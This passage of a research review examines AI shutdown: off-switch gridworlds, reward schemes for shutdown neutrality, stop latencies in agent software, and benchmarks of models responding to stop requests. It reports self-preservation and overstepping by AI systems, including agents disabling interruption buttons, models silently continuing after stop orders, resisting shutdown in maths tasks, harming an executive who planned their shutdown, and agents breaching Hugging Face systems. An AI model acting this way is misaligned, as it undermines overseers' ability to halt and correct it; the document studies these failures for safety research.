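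The main agent could predict this loss, but like the indifferent agent that installed the slow conveyor, it plans as if nobody will press the button.

Holtman found a partial remedy while working on a different problem. In that test, the electric line breaks down at step 10 unless the agent gives up one car at step 3. An agent with only the compensation term lets the line break down, then builds nothing for the rest of the run because it can't build electric cars and each petrol car would earn −2. Holtman therefore added a penalty of 10,000 for every step before the press at which the agent could expect less than 5 from then on if its rewards changed at that step. With this penalty, the agent gave up the car to prevent the breakdown.

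The same penalty could make an agent prepare for a quick stop, although Holtman doesn't use it this way. Suppose the shutdown utility subtracts 1 for each step of winding down. At a discount factor of 0.9, the slow conveyor's 100 steps are worth about −10 and the fast conveyor's single step −1. With a threshold of −5 instead of 5, the agent would give up 0.01 in task utility to install the fast conveyor. The earlier proof that no payment can combine indifference with preparation doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the total without a press doesn't depend on the latency, and with the penalty it does. The designers would still have to choose the threshold, and the agent would have no reason to stop faster than it requires.

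### An off switch that a learning agent can disable

In the off-switch test of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a learning agent walks through a small warehouse to a goal. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The shorter path crosses an interruption tile, which has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. A longer path crosses a button that disables the interruption.

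The detour reduces the agent's reward by only 4 points. If the direct route takes ten steps, for example, it earns 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × (−100) = −30 on average, while the route over the button earns 36. An agent that maximises its reward therefore uses the button.

The researchers trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly in response to reward, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem predicts. To get this result, the researchers had to change Rainbow so that it learned from the action the interruption forced on it rather than the one it had proposed. They ran each algorithm 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs, so the results describe training that went fairly well.

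They attributed the difference to Rainbow being off-policy and A2C being on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt later showed that this explanation does not hold in general.

The test measures safety by the reward in episodes without an interruption, which lowers the score of an agent that takes the detour. The researchers warn that this measure can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, because it could then do anything on the way to the tile in interrupted episodes without affecting its score. An agent that can observe its own stop has this knowledge, so the measure is unsuitable for studying slow stops.

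Later work tried to remove the incentive to disable the switch. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. In a similar grid, the agent left its off switch alone when it was penalised for both increases and decreases in this ability. When only decreases were penalised, it disabled the switch, because an agent that avoids shutdown can pursue those goals at least as well as before.

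*Corrigibility Transformation* uses a grid in which the agent can also refuse a shutdown request. By default, the agent walks straight to the goal and refuses any request on the way. If the designers ban refusals, it goes to the button first. If they reward it for accepting, it goes back to trigger requests that would not otherwise occur. The proposed method scores every action as if the agent had refused, then adds a small bonus for accepting. With the values from the warehouse example and a bonus of 1, walking straight to the goal scores 40 with a refusal and 41 with an acceptance, while the detour scores at most 37. The agent maximizes only its immediate score, so it walks straight to the goal and accepts.

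This method produced the intended behaviour in the gridworld experiments, but it would fall short if stopping took time. If the agent kept the same scoring rule during the stop interval, it would accept the shutdown at every step but otherwise act as if it had refused. For example, a robot holding a heavy load would carry on with its job instead of putting the load down.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) simulates an agent that can switch off its supervisor, whose requests interrupt the agent's own rewards. In the training world, the agent switches the supervisor off if the reward for serving a request is less than about 0.82 times the agent's own reward. To prevent this, the reward for serving requests would have to grow with whatever else the agent could earn. Benavoli and colleagues found the same problem with a fixed bonus.

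### Training an agent not to care how long it runs

Other experiments test whether agents can be trained to have the preferences that Thornley proposes, under which an agent prefers one run to another only if both are the same length. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) placed a simple agent in a grid with coins. A run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a shutdown-delay button, which adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

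The agent repeats the same grid many times and can't remember its earlier runs. In run i, its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1 and was 0.9 in this experiment.

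Suppose the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. In run 11, the exponent is 10 − 10/2 = 5 for another long run and 0 − 10/2 = −5 for a short one. The agent's reward for the best coin is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 in the long run and 0.9⁻⁵ ≈ 1.69 in the short one. It would do well to alternate, but it can't remember which length it chose last. Thornley and colleagues prove that every policy with the highest expected reward chooses each length with probability 1/2 and then collects as much as that length allows.

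The agents are scored on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, −Σ p · log₂ p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the average share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

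Cullen and colleagues extended the experiment to unfamiliar grids by training neural networks with two standard algorithms, A2C and PPO, on 976 grids and testing them on 200 others. These agents can see how many steps remain until shutdown. In a later version, Cullen and colleagues also trained two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on multiple-choice questions about short and long runs.

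| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, ordinary | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one grid | 0.936 | 0.900 | 0.199 | 0.995 |
| PPO, new grids | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.747 |
| A2C, new grids | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.000 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.998 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.944 | 1.000 | 0.709 | 0.999 |

For the language models, "ordinary" means before the extra training. The new reward made every agent far more neutral without greatly reducing any agent's usefulness. It raised usefulness on unfamiliar grids, perhaps because an agent that acts partly at random is less likely to memorise its training grids.

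The usefulness measure does not penalize neutral agents for sometimes choosing shorter runs. In one of the example grids, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, and a neutral agent collects 3 on average, but both have a usefulness of 1. Thorstad objects to this performance loss, which the reported scores leave out.

The reward rule tolerates some error in m, the estimate of what each length is worth. Thornley and colleagues left out the division by m and made one length worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the two values differed by no more than a factor of ten, but an agent with a neutrality of 0.5 chooses one length about 89% of the time.

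### Would a neutral agent leave its shutdown alone?

A neutral agent presses the shutdown-delay button in half of its runs, which seems strange for a safety method. Thornley and colleagues reply that pressing the button in these grids is certain to delay shutdown, while a real agent can only change the odds of being shut down. They rely on Thornley's argument, which they call "somewhat speculative", that an agent with no preference between run lengths won't give anything up to change those odds.

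Cullen and colleagues first tested the new reward by giving a smaller language model the chance to avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Models with ordinary training did so in 91% of cases, and models trained with the new reward did so in 47%. That is a large drop, but we would expect about the same rate from a model that had learned to pick one of two options at random.

The later version has a better test, with 500 questions in which the model can make a longer run more likely. Doing so raises its expected score but lowers its score for each run length, so a neutral agent should never do it. Training reduced the average probability of this choice from 62% to 30% in Qwen and from 42% to 23% in Llama. Random guessing would have moved both towards 50%, so the models had learned something more specific than to guess at random.

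In control questions, Qwen still tended to influence its shutdown when doing so improved its score for each length, as it should under the theory. Llama had become less likely to influence its shutdown even in these cases.

Even at a probability of 30% per chance, Qwen would influence its shutdown at least once about 97% of the time if it had ten separate chances. The researchers also report that the share of questions on which influencing shutdown was the model's most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. The method therefore looks much better if the model always gives its most likely answer than if it samples its answers. This difference matters more when a stop is slow and offers many chances to interfere.

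### Changing the press or using the interval

Nearly all of these simulations concern what the agent does before a stop. Holtman's agent changes the timing of the press, and the warehouse agent disables the interruption. After a press, Holtman's agent keeps running, but its new rewards apply immediately. Only the subagent takes an extra step to stop. The warehouse agent may stay frozen for many steps, losing a point at each, but it can't act during that time.

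The grids with a shutdown-delay button come closest to testing a stop interval. Nobody gives a stop command in these grids, so Thornley, Cullen and their colleagues treat the button as a way to change when shutdown happens. But we could also suppose that someone pressed a stop button just before the run began. The steps until shutdown are then the stop interval. The agent collects reward during this interval and can lengthen it by stepping on the shutdown-delay button. Cullen and colleagues' agents can also observe the countdown.

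On this interpretation, which is not in the papers, the training has the wrong target. Operators who have given a stop command want the agent never to lengthen the interval, but a perfectly neutral agent lengthens it half the time. If run length is measured only up to the command, the agent always presses the delay button, for the reason given in the previous section.

The designers would need a separate reward for what happens after the command. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, subtracting more than 2 for using the delay button would make a coin-maximising agent take the short run. A larger coin would need a larger penalty, so the designers would do better to stop counting coins the agent collects in the extra time.

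A small change to the warehouse test would also show how a delay affects the incentive to disable a switch. Suppose the interruption took effect three steps after the agent crossed the tile, and the goal was within three steps of the tile. The agent would then reach the goal whether or not the interruption occurred, so the detour to the button would only lose it 4 points. If the goal were four steps from the tile, an agent that skipped the button would freeze one step short of the goal half the time, so it would again have a reason to disable the switch.

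## Running AI agents: measured stop delays and responses to stop requests

Researchers choose how long a stop takes in a simulation, but in a deployed agent the delay depends on the language model, the program around it, and the computers and services they use. Researchers have measured a few of these delays directly. More often, they have tested whether a language model stops when asked.

### Delays in the program around the model

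In Joshi's keyboard-interrupt test from the first section, the interrupt came four seconds into a 30-second command, and the program reported the command as aborted while it was still running. The program sent the language model no new requests after the interrupt, so the latency was close to zero for the model and about 26 seconds for the command.

Other ways of stopping gave very different delays. When Joshi killed the whole program after four seconds, the command stopped too in all three runs. In a single run with a 3-second time limit, the program reported that the command had timed out, but the command ran to completion and held up the session for 45 seconds. Killing the program therefore gives the quickest halt, but it prevents the program from cleaning up after itself.

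The false report is a separate problem because a person who reads "aborted" might start editing files that the command is still writing, and a model that receives the same report may plan its next step as if the command had stopped. A step can also run after a stop. Joshi gives the example of an approval request that stays on the screen, so that the step runs if the person then clicks "Allow".

These faults matter because people often stop agents. Over about three weeks of one person's use, the program logged 40 turns that the person stopped and 320 that finished, where a turn is all the work that follows one message. Processes can also continue after the program exits. In 15 of 88 test runs, some that the agent's tools had started were still running one second later, and Joshi didn't measure how long they lasted.

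### Six places to halt an agent

The program is only one of the places where operators can intervene. Perez lists six, each with its own gap:

| Where the halt happens | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The program, which may retry or find another route |
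| The server that runs the program | That company or its cloud provider | The program, if it starts again elsewhere |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The program and the tool calls it has already made |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already in use, since export controls cover only their purchase |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems |

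Halting the agent at any of these places does not recall a message it has sent, reverse a payment it has made or restore a record it has changed. Cutting the power may also destroy the logs people would need to work out what the agent had done.

All six are causing buttons, which need no cooperation from the model. But each one halts a component, and the agent has halted only when its last active component has. Suppose operators act at three places at once, and the model stops after 1 second, the program stops after 20, and an outside service finishes carrying out the agent's last order after 60. The latency is then 60 seconds. If the operators had stopped only the model, the program might have continued until it ran out of instructions.

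Perez surveyed forty laws, policies and company frameworks and found none that provides for a halt at several of these places at once. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate during a test, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Perez points out that the channel through which the agents communicated was another place where operators could have intervened.

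### Stop commands that have to travel

Even with perfect software, agents on different machines can't all halt at the moment of the press. One basic way to spread a command is flooding, a broadcast method covered in *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020). The operator's machine sends the command to its neighbours. The first time a machine receives the command, it passes it on to its own neighbours.

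If a message takes at most one time unit to cross a link, the stop command reaches a machine d links away by time d. When every link takes the full unit, no other method can reach that machine sooner, because the command has to cross at least d links. Confirmation that the machine has halted takes up to another d units to come back.

The time unit includes how long a process takes to check its messages. Suppose an agent has delegated work through three levels of helpers, and each helper reads messages only between commands that last up to 30 seconds. A stop request can then take 90 seconds to reach the last helper, even if the network is almost instantaneous.

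Delegation during the stop makes this worse. Suppose the last helper in a chain keeps handing work to a new one, while the stop command travels along the chain at one link per time unit. If the chain grows at the same rate, the command never reaches the end. If the chain grows half as fast, a command that starts d links behind catches up after 2d time units. A rule against starting new helpers after a press doesn't prevent this, because the last helper hasn't yet received the command.

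When permissions expire unless renewed, an operator can stop a chain of helpers without tracking down each one. Holtman's operations centre works this way, and Perez cites proposals for chips that run only while someone keeps renewing their licence. If every permission lasts ten seconds and each new helper inherits the expiry time of the helper that started it, the whole chain halts within ten seconds of the last renewal, however many helpers it contains.

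### 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* tests buttons that only request a halt. The researchers cut off recordings of AI agents at work partway, inserted a request to stop, and gave each result to a language model, which could stop, postpone the stop, refuse it, or have the request's cryptographic signature checked before deciding.

The recordings came from three sources. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in open-source software. In Terminal-Bench 2, they carry out tasks by typing commands. SWE-chat contains real sessions between developers and a coding agent. The researchers took 50 tasks or sessions from each source and tested seven models with six requests at ten points, for 63,000 trials.

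The requests were a direct order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, a production incident that took priority, a scheduled shutdown, a notice that the task had been cancelled, and a warning that the agent had used 95% of its token budget. A response counted as non-compliant if the model postponed or refused the stop, or carried on with the task. The table gives the percentage of such responses:

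| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

The columns differ in how the stop request was delivered and in their scoring rules, so the differences in results may have little to do with the tasks. On SWE-bench the request replaced the output of the agent's last command, on Terminal-Bench it came after that output, and on SWE-chat it arrived as a message from the user.

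On the two benchmarks, models that didn't comply with a stop request usually carried on without saying so. Only 17% and 29% of non-compliant responses used the options to postpone or refuse, and most of the others issued the next command. On SWE-chat, about 70% of non-compliant responses used one of those options. An operator who watched only for open refusals would therefore miss most of the non-compliance on the benchmarks.

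### Checking who sent the request

The signature check matters because some stop requests are untrustworthy. An attacker can hide one in a file or a web page. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

*ShutdownMod* also planted the overseer's emergency halt in data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks, and the models had no way to check whether it was real. Gemini stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok in 15 and GPT-5.6-Sol in 12. Fable 5 stopped once, and Qwen, which also complied least with real requests, never stopped.

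They also sent all six requests as plain text from the operator, again with no signature to check. Qwen's published non-compliance rate on Terminal-Bench was 47.5% in these runs, compared with 11.7% when it could check a signature. For Fable 5, the rates were 23.0% and 0%. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of being able to check, because any response without a registered stop counted as non-compliant in the plain-text runs, while in the main runs an empty or malformed reply that contained no work on the task went into a separate category.

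Applying the stricter rule to both sets gives the percentage of responses in which the model did not register a stop:

| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, without | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 2.6 | 8.7 | 26.1 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12.4 | 16.0 | 28.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
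| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 23.0 |
| All seven | 3.2 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 17.3 |

On this measure, the check roughly halves the failures to stop, whereas the published figures suggest a five- to eightfold reduction. DeepSeek did much worse with the check on Terminal-Bench, perhaps because it often got the stricter reply format wrong. An agent that sends a malformed reply isn't working on its task at that moment, but the operator has no confirmation that it has stopped.

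Some models refused even after the check had succeeded. These refusals made up 25% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench, 11% on Terminal-Bench and 61% on SWE-chat. Models successfully checked about 74% of all SWE-chat requests, so most refusals there would follow a check even if checking made no difference. The refusal rate after a successful check is more informative. Calculated from the published shares, it was about 0.3% on SWE-bench, 0.9% on Terminal-Bench and 1.1% on SWE-chat, compared with 2.2%, 6.0% and 2.0% for all other responses. The models chose whether to check, so the gap doesn't prove that checking made them more willing to stop.

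Asking for a check also delays a stop by at least one step, because the model needs another response before it can stop. Fable 5 checked every SWE-chat request and GPT-5.6-Sol checked only 23% of them, and both almost always stopped. GPT-5.6-Sol was therefore usually a step faster, but without a check, planted requests were also much more likely to stop it. A program could avoid the delay by checking signatures itself and passing only genuine requests to the model.

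### Unfinished work and the timing of the request

A separate AI model read each non-compliant response and assigned it one reason. The table gives percentages of those responses:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
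| Accepts the stop but chooses "postpone" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

In one case from *ShutdownMod*, Kimi checked whether a scheduled shutdown was genuine, received confirmation that it was, and postponed it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". In another, it hurried to apply its fix after the budget warning, before the budget ran out. That warning produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, although it included an explicit instruction to stop immediately.

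The fifth row probably reflects confusion about the options. In these responses, the agent agreed to stop and asked for no extra time, but selected "postpone" anyway. They make up nearly half of the non-compliance with direct stop orders on SWE-chat, so the rate of actual resistance there is lower than the non-compliance rate.

On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for stop requests in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% for those in the last tenth. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Timing should matter if unfinished work keeps agents going, but responses that described the work as nearly finished account for only about a quarter of the overall rise. Responses that gave no reason account for most of the rest.

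On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% just past the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of the decline came from Qwen, whose rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it called fewer requests suspicious as the work went on. On SWE-chat, the rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5%, but the researchers placed no requests in the first or last tenth of these sessions, so a late rise could have gone unnoticed.

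### Warnings of a shutdown

The models in *ShutdownMod* learned of a stop only when the request arrived. Two well-known earlier experiments tested whether models would act to prevent a stop when they had advance notice of it. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier.

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

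These models had been told to solve the problems, but not yet to accept the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to allow it, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. According to Perez, most models were more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing text that is supposed to take precedence over anything a user types. Perez gives a top rate of 97% for runs with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

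In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues gave the warning much earlier. A model working for a fictional company could learn from emails it read that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon. Perez reports that leading models took harmful action against the executive in 79% to 96% of runs. The experiment measured how models behave when they have several hours' notice and, by design, an opportunity to interfere, not how often such a scenario would arise.

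Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) followed up the experiment with the maths problems. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared in three leading models when they were told how to comply, which was to keep asking for problems. It also disappeared when they were told that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted more after hearing that. The original resistance therefore looks more like a misunderstanding of which instruction took priority, at least in those three models.

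Misaligned behaviour is also less common in more ordinary scenarios. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which the rate was about 16% when the possible motive was to resist shutdown and 26% when it was to save effort. The 16% rate is much lower than the rates in the staged dilemmas, but it would still be far too high for a safety mechanism.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In *ShutdownMod*, two AI judges estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. After the stop request, their average estimate was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. They gave transcripts from real use an average of 0.81, so the SWE-chat trials looked about as natural to them as real work. The scores don't measure whether the tested models recognised the evaluation.

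### One answer is not a latency

Most of these tests record whether a model agreed to stop, but few record how long it took. In *ShutdownMod*, each trial on the two benchmarks ended after the model's first response, or after its second if it asked for a check. The researchers blocked all task commands, and a decision to stop didn't shut down any running process.

The same non-compliance rate is compatible with very different latencies. Suppose an operator repeats the stop request after every step, and a model carries on each time with an independent probability of 11.7%, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench. The chance that it is still running after three requests is 0.117³, or about 0.16%. If the model instead carries on until the job is done in 11.7% of cases and stops at once in the rest, it is still running after three requests in 11.7% of cases, and the latency in those cases is the time the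 job takes. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* comes closer to measuring latency because it counts the commands that follow a halt notice.

Tests of this kind also don't measure what a model does between accepting a stop request and stopping. It might use the remaining steps to close files, or it might finish its task and describe that as cleanup. *ShutdownMod* also acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would get a perfect score. The experiments with advance notice cover some of what these tests miss.

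The stated reasons call for similar caution. Half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason, and the reasons given in the others may not be why the model continued. A model that writes that its work is nearly finished may be continuing for that reason, or it may be producing the kind of explanation that usually accompanies a delay in its training data.

### Deferral and the theorems

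According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably act to keep running, and the same reasoning applies to each step of a slow stop. The models in *ShutdownMod* mostly stopped, so if the theorem applies to them, they mostly preferred stopping once someone had asked. This fits Thorstad's argument that a request changes an agent's preferences. The results for o3 and GPT-5 also fit it, since both models resisted shutdown in most runs until someone told them to allow it.

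The match is loose, though, because the theorem describes an agent with settled preferences. On the two benchmarks, the researchers sampled each model's replies with some randomness, so a model could stop in one trial and carry on in an otherwise identical one. Even at the 0.8% average failure rate for SWE-bench, an operator who made a hundred independent stop requests would have about a 55% chance of at least one failure.

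The off-switch game predicts more specifically that an agent minimising expected harm should obey a suspicious stop request whenever it thinks the chance that the request is genuine exceeds a threshold. If ignoring a genuine request does four times as much harm as obeying a fake one, that threshold is 20%. A successful signature check pushes the chance close to 100%, so doubts about the sender should no longer cause any refusals. Refusals were rarer after a check, but the 0.3% to 1.1% that remained need another explanation, such as the value the model places on finishing.

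The closest prediction for unfinished work comes from the earlier robot that delays stopping to complete a machine. With the same rewards, it delays if it is within three steps of finishing and stops at once otherwise. The late rise on SWE-bench resembles this pattern, but the fall on Terminal-Bench does not. The researchers also didn't measure the number of steps left, and position in a recording is a poor substitute for it.

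The cancellation notice offers a better comparison because it removes the reward for finishing. It stated that nobody would use the model's changes, and non-compliance was lowest with this notice in all three settings: 0.5% on SWE-bench, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-chat. An agent that delays to complete its task would respond this way. But the notice also gave the model a clear reason for the stop, which alone was enough to end resistance in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's follow-up. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the value of the remaining work while keeping the wording of the request the same.
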